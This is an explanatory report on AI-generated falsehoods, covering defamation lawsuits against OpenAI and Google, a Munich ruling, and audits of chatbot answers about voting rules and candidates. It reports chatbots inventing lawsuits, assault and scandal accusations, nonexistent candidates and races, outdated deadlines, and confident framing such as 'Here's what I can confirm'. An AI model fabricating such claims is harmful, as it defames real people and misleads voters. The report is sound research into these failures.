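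The first known American ruling with detailed reasons concerns the radio host Mark Walters. In 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had filed against Washington state's attorney general. ChatGPT accurately summarised passages that Riehl pasted in. When he gave it a link to the full complaint, it replied that it could not open the link, but after repeated attempts it produced a summary in which Walters was the foundation's treasurer and was accused of embezzlement. Walters was not a party to the lawsuit, and nobody had accused him of embezzlement.

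Judge Tracie Cason let the libel case Walters v. OpenAI go forward in January 2024 without a detailed explanation, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward* reports. She ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* summarises her reasons.

Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the answer as fact. OpenAI's terms of use warned that ChatGPT could be inaccurate. ChatGPT had also told Riehl that it could not open the link and that its knowledge stopped at a cutoff date, which was before the lawsuit. Riehl had a copy of the real complaint and testified that he did not believe the answer at first. He established that it was false within about ninety minutes. Goldman points out in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that Riehl was also on the foundation's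 board, so he knew far more about the subject than most readers would.

Cason also found no fault on OpenAI's part. Walters offered no evidence of what a careful AI company would have done, or that OpenAI had done less, and OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors. Walters argued that it was negligent to release a chatbot known to make things up. Cason rejected this because it would amount to strict liability, which holds a defendant liable however careful it has been. She classed Walters as a public figure, at least on gun rights, so he also had to prove actual malice, and he could not.

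Finally, Walters admitted that the answer had not harmed him. He could not recover punitive damages either, partly because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction, which Georgia law requires.

Each of these grounds was enough to defeat the claim, and Haynes Boone considers the facts unlikely to recur. The ruling is therefore a poor guide to a case in which a reader believed the answer and acted on it. Cason's finding on negligence is also open to challenge in a later case. Walters gave her no standard to apply other than the industry's, and leading an industry proves reasonable care only if the industry is careful enough.

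### Disclaimers as a defence

Cason treated OpenAI's warnings as evidence that a reasonable reader would not take the answer as fact, and that OpenAI had been careful and had not acted with actual malice.

But the warnings Riehl saw were unusually specific. A reply that the system cannot open a document gives the user a direct reason to doubt its summary of that document, unlike the standard notice that a chatbot can make mistakes. In experiments, general warnings of this kind did little to reduce reliance.

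A court could still accept a general notice as a defence, because the test is what a reasonable reader would believe, and a reasonable reader may be more careful than most real readers. Quinn Emanuel doubts that courts will accept this defence while companies market their systems as accurate research assistants. Funk and Anderson advise companies that disclaimers alone are not enough.

### Wolf River Electric

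The solar company Wolf River Electric has much better evidence of damage than Walters had. Its complaint, *LTL LED, LLC v. Google LLC* (2025), describes an AI overview that its employees found in September 2024. The overview described Wolf River as "currently facing a lawsuit from the Minnesota Attorney General" over deceptive sales practices, although the attorney general had never sued the company.

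None of the four sources cited in the overview reported a lawsuit against Wolf River. Two were about a real 2022 lawsuit against other solar companies and didn't mention Wolf River. The others were a newspaper article about hidden fees and a customer review. Google's system probably combined the real lawsuit with pages about Wolf River. Overviews for similar searches gave different dates for the supposed lawsuit, including 2022 and March 2024. Google's search box also suggested "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" to people who typed the company's name, which may have led customers to the accusation when they were looking for something else.

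Wolf River's sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024, and former customers told them they had cancelled because of the supposed lawsuit, PPC Land reports. In March 2025 one customer cancelled a $150,000 contract even though the chief executive had explained that the accusation was false. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), Eugene Volokh considers the case considerably stronger than some earlier ones. Wolf River can point to particular lost sales, and it appears not to be a public figure, so it would not have to prove actual malice to win compensation for its actual losses.

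The size of the loss is less certain. Wolf River claimed $24.7 million for 2024 and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. The cancelled contracts it documents add up to hundreds of thousands of dollars, so even the low estimate is more than a hundred times larger. Most of the claim must therefore rest on customers who never contacted the company or on other indirect losses. These losses may be real, but Wolf River will have to separate them from sales it lost for other reasons, such as bad reviews or weaker demand for solar panels.

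The case has so far been about procedure. Google moved it to federal court, where, according to Volokh, judges have a reputation for dismissing more cases on procedural grounds. On 9 January 2026 a federal judge sent it back to Minnesota's state court because Google had missed a thirty-day deadline by almost two months. In its memorandum, written after that decision, Quinn Emanuel describes the case as still pre-trial.

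### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, an activist known for campaigning against corporate diversity programmes, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025 for $15 million. His complaint lists 22 statements that Google's AI systems produced between 14 August and 17 October that year. According to these statements, several women had accused him of sexual assault, he had taken part in the January 2021 riot at the US Capitol, and he had shot a man in the leg. Starbuck alleges that the systems also invented sources. A Google spokesperson replied that the issues mostly concerned errors by Bard, an earlier chatbot, that the company had addressed in 2023 (PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*), but all 22 statements date from 2025.

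Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Starbuck had not identified who received the statements, shown actual malice, or described any damage that Tennessee law, which Google said applied, would recognise. In July 2026 the judge rejected all three arguments (Adams, 2026, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*). At this stage a Delaware judge has to accept the claimant's factual allegations and decide only whether the claim could possibly succeed.

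This low threshold mattered most for the evidence of publication. Starbuck described two people who had approached him about the accusations. He also reported output from Google's AI that put the number of users it had given false statements about him at 2,843,917. Google objected that he was treating its AI as unreliable about everything except this number. Adams held that the number might be right, since the system might keep track of its users. But a language model could also have made it up, along with the supposed admission that Google had deliberately engineered the AI to damage political opponents of Google's executives.

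Starbuck's complaints to Google are better evidence of fault. He complained publicly in December 2023 and February 2024, and he wrote to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements. If his letters identified the same accusations, and the responsible staff could have stopped them but did nothing, he could argue that the staff knew the statements were false. Adams had not seen the letters. The letters may have covered only some of the accusations, because Starbuck could warn Google only about statements its model had already made. Google may have had no warning, for example, about the invented shooting, which appeared two months after the second letter.

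Adams accepted that emotional distress could be enough to show damage, even under Tennessee law. Starbuck had described his fear that someone would attack him or his family because of the accusations.

The judge did not decide whether Google had defamed Starbuck. Google had assumed, for this motion only, that an AI answer can be defamatory, and she did not rule on that either. She also left the disclaimers for later because she had no evidence of which warnings users had seen. To win, Starbuck will need clear and convincing evidence that particular people at Google acted with actual malice. He may also have to find the two people who approached him, which his lawyer acknowledged could be difficult. But Delaware law does not require him to prove that they believed the accusations. A reader who doubts the claim, as Riehl did, would therefore be less of an obstacle there than in Georgia.

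Starbuck had earlier sued Meta, whose chatbot also falsely connected him with the Capitol riot. They settled in August 2025, and Meta reportedly agreed to hire him as a consultant on political bias in its AI. The other terms are undisclosed. A settlement sets no precedent, but the law firm Quinn Emanuel thinks this one may show that ignoring complaints weakens a company's bargaining position.

### Section 230

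Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, protects websites from liability for content that others provide. A person defamed in a Facebook post can generally sue whoever wrote it but not Facebook. Quinn Emanuel calls it unsettled whether the law also covers text that a company's own AI system generates. Neither Cason's ruling in *Walters* nor Google's three arguments in *Starbuck* relied on Section 230.

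Funk and Anderson report that courts distinguish between hosting other people's content and contributing materially to it. If an AI overview copied a false accusation word for word from a website, Google could reasonably argue that the website had provided it. That argument is much weaker in Wolf River's case if, as the company alleges, none of the linked pages contained the accusation.

The overview about the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac probably falls in between. If it merged him with another man, each sentence may have had an accurate source, but Google's system would have supplied the false connection between the two men. That connection would have made the text defamatory, so Section 230 arguably should not protect Google.

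### A German court holds Google responsible

A court in Munich has answered a similar question under German law. Two publishing companies complained about AI overviews that appeared in January 2026 in searches for their online shop's name with the German word for "scam". Google's search box had suggested adding the word. One overview began by affirming that the shop was known for dubious business practices. It connected the publishers with companies they had nothing to do with, and its first cited source was a law firm's article that did not mention the publishers.

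Google argued that the overview only displayed information from other websites, and that users could check the links. In May 2026, Munich Regional Court I (2026) rejected both arguments. The judges held that the overview was Google's own statement, because it organised the material in its own words and made claims that appeared in none of the sources. They compared people who read only an overview with people who read only a newspaper's front page. A publisher is responsible for a self-contained false headline even if the article inside corrects it. The judges added that an overview would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

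The court issued an injunction that bars Google from repeating most of the disputed statements, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. The publishers did not have to prove negligence or actual malice, as they might have in an American claim for damages. Google had the burden of proving that the most damaging factual claims were true. But the injunction is preliminary and comes from a court of first instance, and the court awarded no compensation.

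The publishers won only part of their case. The court refused to ban a statement that they worked with a debt collection agency, because the claim was not damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google and the publishers had not shown it to be false.

Days later, a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI search results. It reasoned that users understand the results as summaries of other websites, according to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026). The two rulings do not directly conflict because they concern different areas of law, but the courts made different assumptions about readers. The experiments on citations better support the Munich court's view, because most people did not open the links. Someone may know that a summary comes from other websites and still believe it is accurate.

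### Arguments for and against liability

Funk and Anderson argue that companies should take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm, and that those who profit from AI-generated statements should be responsible for their accuracy. AI companies know that their models sometimes generate false accusations, even if they cannot predict which ones. They can test for the problem before releasing a model, while the victim can do almost nothing to prevent it.

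Insurance is another reason to make the company pay. Funk and Anderson list several kinds of policy that an AI company might use, and the company can spread the cost over millions of customers. A private person like Arve Hjalmar Holmen has no reason to insure himself against an invented murder conviction, so he bears the whole loss if the company is not liable.

The Munich judges added that the victim may have nobody else to sue. The websites the overview drew on had not made the false statement, so an injunction against them would achieve nothing. If Google were responsible only for obvious violations, the publishers could have had no effective remedy.

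The main objection to automatic liability for damages is that every current model makes some errors, so a company would be liable however careful it was. This argument persuaded Cason. Gibson Dunn, the firm that defended OpenAI, argues that both Georgia law and the US Constitution require a claimant to prove fault. The objection is strong, but it is much weaker against an order to stop repeating a statement that the company already knows to be false.

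Another objection to liability is free speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects a platform's decisions about how to arrange and present other people's speech. Funk and Anderson see the ruling as an early guide for defending AI companies, but a lawsuit invented by a model is not other people's speech. The Munich judges accepted that Google could invoke freedom of expression under German law but gave its interest less weight, because an algorithm had produced the text and nobody was expressing a conviction through it.

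Liability could also deprive users of helpful answers. Manic (2026) predicts in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says About You* that AI search systems will become more cautious and stop naming businesses that they might confuse with others. Grünecker likewise warns that companies could restrict their systems too much. Some of the harm would fall on the people liability is meant to protect, since a small firm with a common name could lose customers if AI overviews left it out.

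This prediction is reasonable, but the Munich case shows that companies can avoid an error without withholding an answer. By the time the court heard the case, Google's overviews had changed, and some warned users not to confuse the publishers with the dubious company, which was more useful than either the false accusation or no answer.

A compromise is to hold a company responsible once someone has told it about a specific false statement. This avoids strict liability for errors that nobody has reported and gives the company a reason to take complaints seriously. The publishers' experience suggests that companies need one. When the publishers wrote to Google on 2 February 2026, it replied that it could not process the complaint and referred them to an online form. A similar overview appeared on 10 February, and two weeks later Google asked for more information.

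Such a rule would work better for AI overviews than for private chats, because a business can search for its own name and take a screenshot, but it cannot report a chat it never sees.

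## Wrong answers about how to vote

A wrong registration deadline defames nobody, so a voter misled by one cannot sue for defamation, as Wolf River Electric sued Google. Audits published in 2026 found faults in 0% to 29% of answers about voting. The rates differed mostly because the auditors asked different questions and counted different things as faults.

### Why models get voting rules wrong

The United States has about 10,000 election jurisdictions, and they publish their rules in different ways, according to *Powering the Election Information Infrastructure AI Depends On* (2026) by Democracy Works, a nonprofit that collects voting information from election officials and supplies it to technology companies. Local details are therefore often the kind of rarely mentioned fact that models get wrong.

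The rules also change between elections, while pages with the old rules stay online. When the signature on an Arizona mail ballot doesn't match the one on file, the voter can "cure" it by confirming that the ballot is theirs. The deadline for elections that included a federal office used to be five business days after Election Day, but a newer law set it at five calendar days for 2024 to 2026. In November 2026 this moved the deadline from Tuesday the 10th to Sunday the 8th, so a voter who followed the old rule and waited until Monday would have been too late.

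An answer about voting that gets a date wrong by two days can be as bad as no answer, even though the same error would be minor on most subjects. It can be worse than no answer because the voter stops looking for the right date.

### The tests of 2024

In January 2024 the AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the news outlet Proof News and a laboratory at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, tested five models on questions that voters might ask. *AI chatbots not ready for election prime time, study shows* (Mufarech, 2024) reports that the testers were more than 40 election officials, journalists and AI experts. They rated 51% of the answers inaccurate, 40% harmful, 38% incomplete and 13% biased, according to VOA. An answer could receive more than one label.

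Meta's Llama 2 invented a service called "Vote by Text" for Californians, although no state allows voting by text message. Nevada lets people register on Election Day, but four of the five models answered that registration closed weeks earlier, PBS reports. AI Democracy Projects' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (2024) argues that hundreds of smaller mistakes could also do harm if contradictory answers make voting seem so complicated that people give up.

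Meta objected that the testers had used the developer interface (API) and that its public chatbot would have given more accurate answers. The testers acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun that the two don't always give the same answers.

After Joe Biden left the presidential race in the summer of 2024, xAI's chatbot Grok wrongly answered that the deadline for changing the names on the ballot had passed in nine states. Five secretaries of state, who oversee elections in their states, wrote to xAI's owner, Elon Musk, that August to ask for a correction. Grok then began directing people with election questions to the government website Vote.gov.

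### Ordinary questions in ten states

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), from the research organisation Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), is the largest of the 2026 audits. In June 2026, ISD collected 2,400 answers from six models with web search switched on. For each of ten states, the researchers wrote 15 ordinary questions, such as "Can someone else return my ballot for me in Ohio?", and five questions that contained or hinted at a false or misleading claim. They put every question to every model once in English and once in Spanish. Analysts compared the answers to the ordinary questions with reference answers they had checked against official sources.

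In English, 71% of the answers to ordinary questions were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete, 6% were outdated and 6% were inaccurate in some other way. The percentages don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Model | Accurate and complete in English | Accurate and complete in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 89% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 84% | under 64% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 66% | about 56% |
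| Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 64% | about 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% | 40% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 38% |

Muse Spark twice gave Election Day as 4 November instead of 3 November. Several answers wrongly suggested that anyone may return another person's ballot, which is a crime in some states. On the Arizona signature question, every model except Gemini gave the old deadline of five business days.

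De la Fuente and colleagues treat the outdated and inaccurate answers, 12% of the total, as the ones that could seriously mislead a voter. That figure excludes incomplete answers, even though, by their definition, someone who follows an incomplete answer could still miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected. Some of these answers didn't mention that a voter without the required identification can cast a provisional ballot, which officials set aside and count if they can confirm that the voter is eligible.

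Other false answers were too strict. Models wrote that Pennsylvania could reject a mail ballot merely because the voter had misdated the envelope, although a court ruled in 2025 that it could not. Others wrote that the witness for a Minnesota absentee ballot must be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary, but any adult US citizen has qualified since 2024. A voter who believes the Pennsylvania answer will probably date the envelope carefully. Someone who believes the Minnesota answer could fail to find such a witness and give up on voting.

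The wording of a question also affected the answers. Utah asks mail voters for four digits from an identity document, but in 2026 it still counts a ballot without them if the signature matches. When the question was about this rule, 10 of 12 answers explained the exception. Of the 36 answers to three broader questions about voting by mail, nine mentioned the digits and only four explained the exception. A voter who doesn't know a rule exists can't ask about it, so the broad questions are probably the better guide to what most people see.

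Models handled the misleading questions much better. They rejected the claim in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones, and endorsed it in no more than 2%. Most of these claims were well known, such as the idea that voting machines are connected to the internet, and journalists had already debunked them in many articles, so the result may not hold for a new rumour about one county.

### The gap between English and Spanish

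Answers to ordinary questions were accurate and complete 71% of the time in English and 55% of the time in Spanish. Each figure is based on 900 answers, so the 16-point gap is far too large to be due to chance. Incomplete answers account for about 10 of those points. Outdated or inaccurate answers, which made up 12% of the total in English and 18% in Spanish, account for the other six.

The gap between Spanish and English was widest on some of the simplest questions. When asked in Spanish whether people can vote by mail in a given state, the models gave an accurate and complete answer 42% of the time, compared with 77% in English. Muse Spark gave such an answer in Spanish for only one of the ten states.

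Spanish answers were at least as long as English ones and cited a similar mix of sources, so the models seem to have found much the same information but left out more of the important parts in Spanish. Literal translation caused some of the confusion, for example by making it hard to tell a polling place from a county election office. Another possible cause is that models sometimes answer without searching. Only a third of the answers without citations were complete, and fewer than one in ten of those in Spanish were.

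Spanish-speaking voters are therefore more likely to get an answer that is true as far as it goes but leaves out a step.

### No errors, but missing candidates

The nonprofit States United tested ChatGPT and Google's AI overviews twice. According to its *AI and Elections* (2026), 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's contained a factual error in September and October 2025. In January and February 2026, the researchers found no errors in 402 responses.

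The improvement is probably real but smaller than it looks. The first round covered six states and included only questions about how to register and when the primary and general elections were. The second covered three states and a wider set of questions. Google had also begun to show bare lists of links instead of summaries. These lists made up at least 79 of the 402 responses and could not give a wrong deadline because they gave none.

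States United recorded omissions separately from errors. ChatGPT left out at least one declared candidate in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor. The published percentages fit 16 incomplete lists out of 18, so the exact rate is uncertain, but omissions were clearly common. Every list for Arizona was incomplete, compared with 44.4% for Pennsylvania. At least nine people had declared in Arizona, and others could still file. Some of the missing candidates may have declared only recently, and the lists might have improved once filing closed.

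A voter who gets an incomplete list of candidates still knows how to vote, but may not learn that someone they would have preferred is running. Models probably miss candidates most easily when they have little press coverage.

### A test just before the midterms

In October 2026 the consulting firm Dewey Square Group tested seven AI products for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG). Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises NPR's report on the results. Of the answers about voting logistics, 13.9% were outdated or inaccurate. The errors in 5.9% of answers could lead a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

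Claude gave wrong or outdated voting information about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. The other four products averaged about 7%, assuming all seven answered the same number of questions. In one answer, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones, so a voter who relied on them could have missed the chance to register.

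Anthropic objected that IFPG had run some of its tests through the API, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG replied that it had compared Claude's answers through the API and on the web and found them similar. OpenAI objected to a separate experiment, in which NPR pressed chatbots to recommend candidates, saying it was unrepresentative of how most voters use ChatGPT. That objection doesn't address the 13.9% figure. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers to election questions.

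### Why the rates run from 0% to 29%

The choice of chatbots explains part of the range. The range is much narrower for OpenAI's system alone. States United found errors in 0% of its answers and IFPG in about 10%, while ISD found about 11% of GPT-5.5's English answers wrong or incomplete. Progress over time cannot explain the range, because States United found no errors in early 2026, and ISD and IFPG found many later that year.

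The error rates depend most on whether omissions count as errors. Without omissions, ISD's rate falls from 29% to 12%, close to IFPG's 13.9%. If States United had counted them, ChatGPT's rate on the governor question would have risen from 0% to 88.9%.

The Arizona signature deadline shows how the three audits differ. The table compares the answer that five of ISD's six models gave with a hypothetical one that explains how to confirm a signature but gives no deadline.

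| Audit | "Five business days" | No deadline given |
|---|---|---|
| ISD | Outdated, so part of both the 12% and the 29% | Incomplete, so part of the 29% only |
| States United | Factual error | Incomplete, but not an error |
| IFPG | Outdated and able to mislead, so part of both the 13.9% and the 5.9% | Probably not an error |

States United would have scored the first answer as an error, but it never asked about mismatched signatures. Its questions, such as when the general election is, mostly had short answers that appear on many web pages. ISD also asked about exceptions and second chances, and current and former election officials helped it choose questions that voters ask.

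ISD also picked states where the rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so its results probably overstate the national error rate. Across those ten states, the share of outdated and inaccurate answers ranged from 7% in Georgia to 28% in Ohio. In Arizona, no model gave accurate and complete answers more than 70% of the time, and de la Fuente and colleagues think this suggests the current rules were hard to find online. In Ohio, the share of accurate and complete answers ranged from 30% to 83% depending on the model, so the information was available and some models used it much better than others.

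Testing through an API could raise or lower the error rate. ISD used an API for every model except Meta's, so the models may have answered without the instructions and election notices that companies add to their apps. The testers also had no saved chats or personal details that could affect an answer. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* describes an MIT project that studies such differences, though the researchers consider it too early for firm conclusions.

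ISD asked each question only once per model and language, and a second attempt might have produced a different answer. Chance differences largely cancel out over 900 answers, but they matter more for one model in one state, where a percentage is based on 30 answers. The ranking of models within a state is therefore much less reliable than the overall gap between English and Spanish.

The relevant figures for a voter's risk of getting a false answer are 12% and 13.9%, which are averages over good and bad chatbots. None of the audits followed voters to see whether anyone acted on a wrong answer.

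### Searches and links to official websites

Developers have tried to get models to look up current rules. Anthropic gave two Claude models more than 600 prompts about the midterms (*An update on our election safeguards*, 2026). Opus 4.7 searched the web for 92% of them and Sonnet 4.6 for 95%, but the test did not measure whether the answers were right. Two months later, ISD tested Sonnet 4.6 with search available and found only 64% of its English answers accurate and complete.

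Links let voters check an answer with the office that sets the deadline. In early 2026, ChatGPT mentioned the state's election website in only 39.4% of its answers. It usually left the link out when it could answer the question itself, but it mentioned the website in 88.2% of answers about the nearest polling place, because it couldn't answer those without an address and had to send the voter elsewhere.

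When people ask Claude about voting, Anthropic shows them a banner that links to TurboVote, a service run by Democracy Works. The banner is separate from the generated answer, so it appears even when the answer is wrong. But people have to click the link for it to help, and in earlier experiments most readers ignored the links they were given.

An official page can also be out of date. ISD advises election offices to look for old pages and PDFs on their own websites, because a search may return a government website's instructions from the last election cycle.

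### Google's switch to links only

Google made a more drastic change on about 2 February 2026, in the middle of States United's second round, when its search engine began to replace written summaries on election questions with lists of links. Google switched back to summaries on a few days that month, and it seems to have kept them for other subjects throughout.

The summaries had averaged 224.5 words and 3.7 links. The new responses had nine words of text and an average of 9.6 links. They could not contain a wrong deadline, but they no longer explained anything or indicated which source to trust.

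States United reports that mentions of the state election website fell from 55.6% to 0%. The drop was less severe than it sounds, because the researchers counted only recommendations in the written text. When they were not signed in to Google, the lists still contained an average of 1.6 links to state government pages, though voters had to pick them out from the other eight links.

Whether this helps depends on how good the missing summaries would have been. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, an AI system had to be right about 75% of the time for its users to do as well as people who searched for themselves. By that threshold, ISD's English and Spanish answers would both pass if only false answers counted as wrong, with 88% and 82% right. If incomplete answers counted too, English would fall just short at 71% and Spanish well short at 55%. The threshold for voting could easily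 be different, but the comparison suggests that a list of links is a better substitute for the Spanish answers than for the English ones, which were right more often.

States United asked Google's AI why the format had changed. It replied that the aims included reducing hallucinations and making AI search easier to earn money from. This is poor evidence of Google's motives, because the model could have invented these reasons. Google had already restricted AI answers about elections in 2024, saying people needed reliable information. Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, describes the missing summaries as a continuation of that policy. In June 2026 he found that Google's chatbot Gemini and its conversational search, AI Mode, did answer election questions. A voter could therefore get either links or a written answer from Google, depending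 on which of its products they used.

### Official data inside the chatbot

A third approach is to give the model a database of current rules, so it doesn't have to find them on the open web. Democracy Works employs people to collect dates and polling places from election offices and keep them up to date. A chatbot can take its answer from this data, send the voter to a page that uses it, or both.

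The search company Perplexity used the data in an election guide in 2024, though Bernard found the guide inactive in June 2026. On 9 September, Richardson (2026) announced in *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* that Google was adding official data to AI overviews, AI Mode and Gemini. By 20 October the data was also available in ChatGPT to American users in all languages, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). States such as Texas and Ohio close registration about a month before an election, so voters there who asked ChatGPT after OpenAI's announcement were too late to register.

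This remedy fits the errors found in the audits better than the other remedies do. A database replaces many old pages with one current date, which is the same whether the question is in English or Spanish. It also puts the right answer where the voter is already looking, which matters if few people click on links. Democracy Works makes this argument and has an interest in it, but the experiments on citations support it.

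The data should help less with conditional rules, such as what happens to an Ohio ballot cast at the wrong polling place, because the answer is an explanation and not just a date. The model still has to choose the right entry and describe it correctly. The data's effect on accuracy is unknown, because ISD and States United finished testing before it arrived and IFPG's October results don't compare answers with and without it.

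The data covers elections down to the level of school boards, but only in communities of more than 5,000 people, according to Democracy Works' *Continuing Our Partnership with Google for the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026). In smaller communities, a chatbot still has to rely on whatever the county has put online.

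## Invented candidates, contests and scandals

Besides deadlines and polling places, voters need to know who is standing and what those candidates have done. Chatbots have answered such questions with candidates, contests and scandals that do not exist. Voters can catch some of these errors by reading the ballot paper, which won't list an invented candidate, but they can't use it to check a made-up scandal about a real one.

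### The Scottish Parliament election

In *Electoral Hallucinations* (2026), the British think tank Demos tested five services before the Scottish Parliament election of 7 May 2026: ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Google's AI overviews and the companion chatbot Replika. Robinson reports in *A Scottish Post* that on 27 March the researchers asked each service 75 questions about three real constituencies.

Of the responses, 34.1% contained a factual error (25.3% were partly accurate and 8.75% were entirely inaccurate). Another 55.6% were entirely accurate. The remaining 10% or so were not classified either way, perhaps because the service declined to answer. The blog post *AI answers are a new vector for election disinformation* gives the share of wrong answers as 44.4%, but that includes this last 10%.

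Some of the errors have simple explanations. One answer wrongly stated that voters needed to bring identification to a Scottish Parliament election. UK general elections require it, and the model probably applied that better-known rule. Another answer was outdated and described a fraud investigation into the Scottish National Party as still under way against people the authorities had already cleared.

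Other errors were fabrications, including a candidate who did not exist. Local Government Lawyer's *Thinktank urges Government to close regulatory gap on “unreliable” AI services* quotes Demos as finding an invented expenses scandal on one occasion and an invented nepotism scandal on another. Robinson says these were answers to a question about what scandals surrounded a candidate. That question has a false premise if the candidate has no scandals, and models often answer as if a false premise were true. The test therefore shows that a chatbot can invent a scandal when asked for one, but not how often it would bring one up unprompted.

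Replika made errors in 56.4% of its responses, ChatGPT in 46.2%, Gemini in 21.8% and Grok in 8.97%. These percentages correspond to whole numbers of responses only if each chatbot gave 78 responses rather than 75, and the overall figures fit a total of 320. That would leave about eight responses for the AI overviews, too few to judge them. A quarter of the sample would also have come from Replika, which few people are likely to consult about an election. Without Replika, the overall error rate would be about 27%.

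The ranking is almost the reverse of Forum AI's, in which ChatGPT had the lowest error rate and Grok the highest. Both gaps are too large to be due to chance, so the two tests must have differed in their questions, their versions of the chatbots or what they counted as an error. A voter could not safely use either ranking to choose a chatbot.

Demos covered three of Scotland's 73 constituencies. It tested on one day, March 27, so its results cannot show whether an error lasted until the election or disappeared on the next attempt. The vote was also almost six weeks away, and there was less on the web about the candidates than there would be in May.

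Just before the election to the Welsh parliament, the Senedd, BBC Wales posed as fictional voters and found similar errors in the answers of several leading chatbots. Some answers put the voter in the wrong constituency, left out real candidates or named people who were not standing. Gemini suggested a Senedd member who had died in 2025, and Claude wrongly reported that the leader of the party Plaid Cymru had stepped down. Yet all the chatbots described the new Welsh electoral system accurately, according to CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This fits the tendency of language models to make more errors about subjects that are rarely written about, since the voting system had received national coverage and most of the candidates had not.

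### Voter guides for every American county

*The Washington Post* ran a much larger test before the US midterms, described in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026). The newspaper asked six popular chatbots for guides to the races and candidates at addresses in every US county, and analysed more than 3,000 guides.

Every voter had a race for the House of Representatives on the ballot, so every guide should have named a congressional district. The chatbot named none in 48% of the guides. Of the guides that named one, 22% named the wrong one, so about 11% of all guides had the wrong district and about 41% had the right one.

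Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, reports both percentages correctly in the text, but the line under the headline reads "A nearly 48-percent error rate". Readers can tell when a guide is missing their district, whereas a guide with the wrong district leads them to compare candidates they cannot vote for.

Claude and Amazon's Alexa+ each gave a wrong district for more than one address in five. ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode were wrong least often, but only because they usually gave no district. Tests of general knowledge show the same trade-off between answering more questions and making fewer errors.

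The 11% is an average over counties, not voters, so a county with a few hundred residents counts as much as Los Angeles County. Small counties usually lie within one district, which makes the question easier, but fewer web pages cover them. The rate for a typical voter could therefore be higher or lower.

Jevin West, who co-founded a research centre on misinformation at the University of Washington, told the newspaper that facts such as who is running do not change very fast. Most election facts do change slowly, but congressional districts were less stable in 2026. Texas, California and other states had redrawn theirs the year before, so an old page could easily give the wrong district for an address.

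ChatGPT and Alexa listed US Senate races that did not exist, errors that old pages do not explain. ChatGPT's guide for an address in Missouri included a Senate race, although neither of the state's seats was up for election. Alexa listed the seat of Chuck Schumer of New York as up in 2026, two years early. Senators serve six-year terms, so a system that has the year a senator was last elected can add six to get the year of the next election. A voter who believed either guide would have found no such race on the ballot and lost little more than the time spent reading about it.

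Wyoming did have a Senate race, but Claude named the wrong candidates. It introduced its list with "Here's what I can confirm" and named Curt Meier, who was running for re-election as state treasurer, and Ana Cordova, who was running for superintendent of public instruction. Because both were candidates in Wyoming that year, a hasty search for either name might have made the error more convincing.

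In one answer about Maryland, Google's AI Mode placed an address from the 4th district in the 5th, then listed Steny Hoyer as a candidate there, although he had announced his retirement in January.

Schaul and Duncan publish rates only for the districts. They give the invented races and misplaced candidates as examples, so readers can't tell whether such errors appeared in 1% of the guides or 20%.

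### A machine-written source for a machine-written answer

The newspaper traced some of the errors to voter-guide websites, many of which appeared to be made by AI. In the clearest case, myvotega.com, which labels much of its content as AI-generated, listed Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong congressional district. ChatGPT cited the page and repeated the error.

Kevin Cronin, who runs the site, was surprised that ChatGPT had used it. "I'm just a guy with a laptop," he told the newspaper. He corrected the page. A search engine may rank such a site highly for a question about Burke County because few other pages answer the question directly. The official source may be a map or an address lookup tool, which can be harder for a chatbot to read than a sentence.

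The link in ChatGPT's answer led to a real page that supported the false claim, so a voter who made the usual check of opening the source would not have caught the error. To catch it, the voter had to find out who wrote the page or consult a second source. Agreement between two chatbots is weak confirmation if both relied on the same website.

One of the chatbots' most frequent sources was The Ballot Brief, a largely AI-generated site run by a former executive of the video platform Rumble. Its founder replied that accuracy was very important to him and that the site uses official government sources. Machine-written voter guides can be accurate, and a careful one could fill a gap in places without a local newspaper. But they also make it easy to publish a page on each of America's 3,000 or so counties without anyone checking them all.

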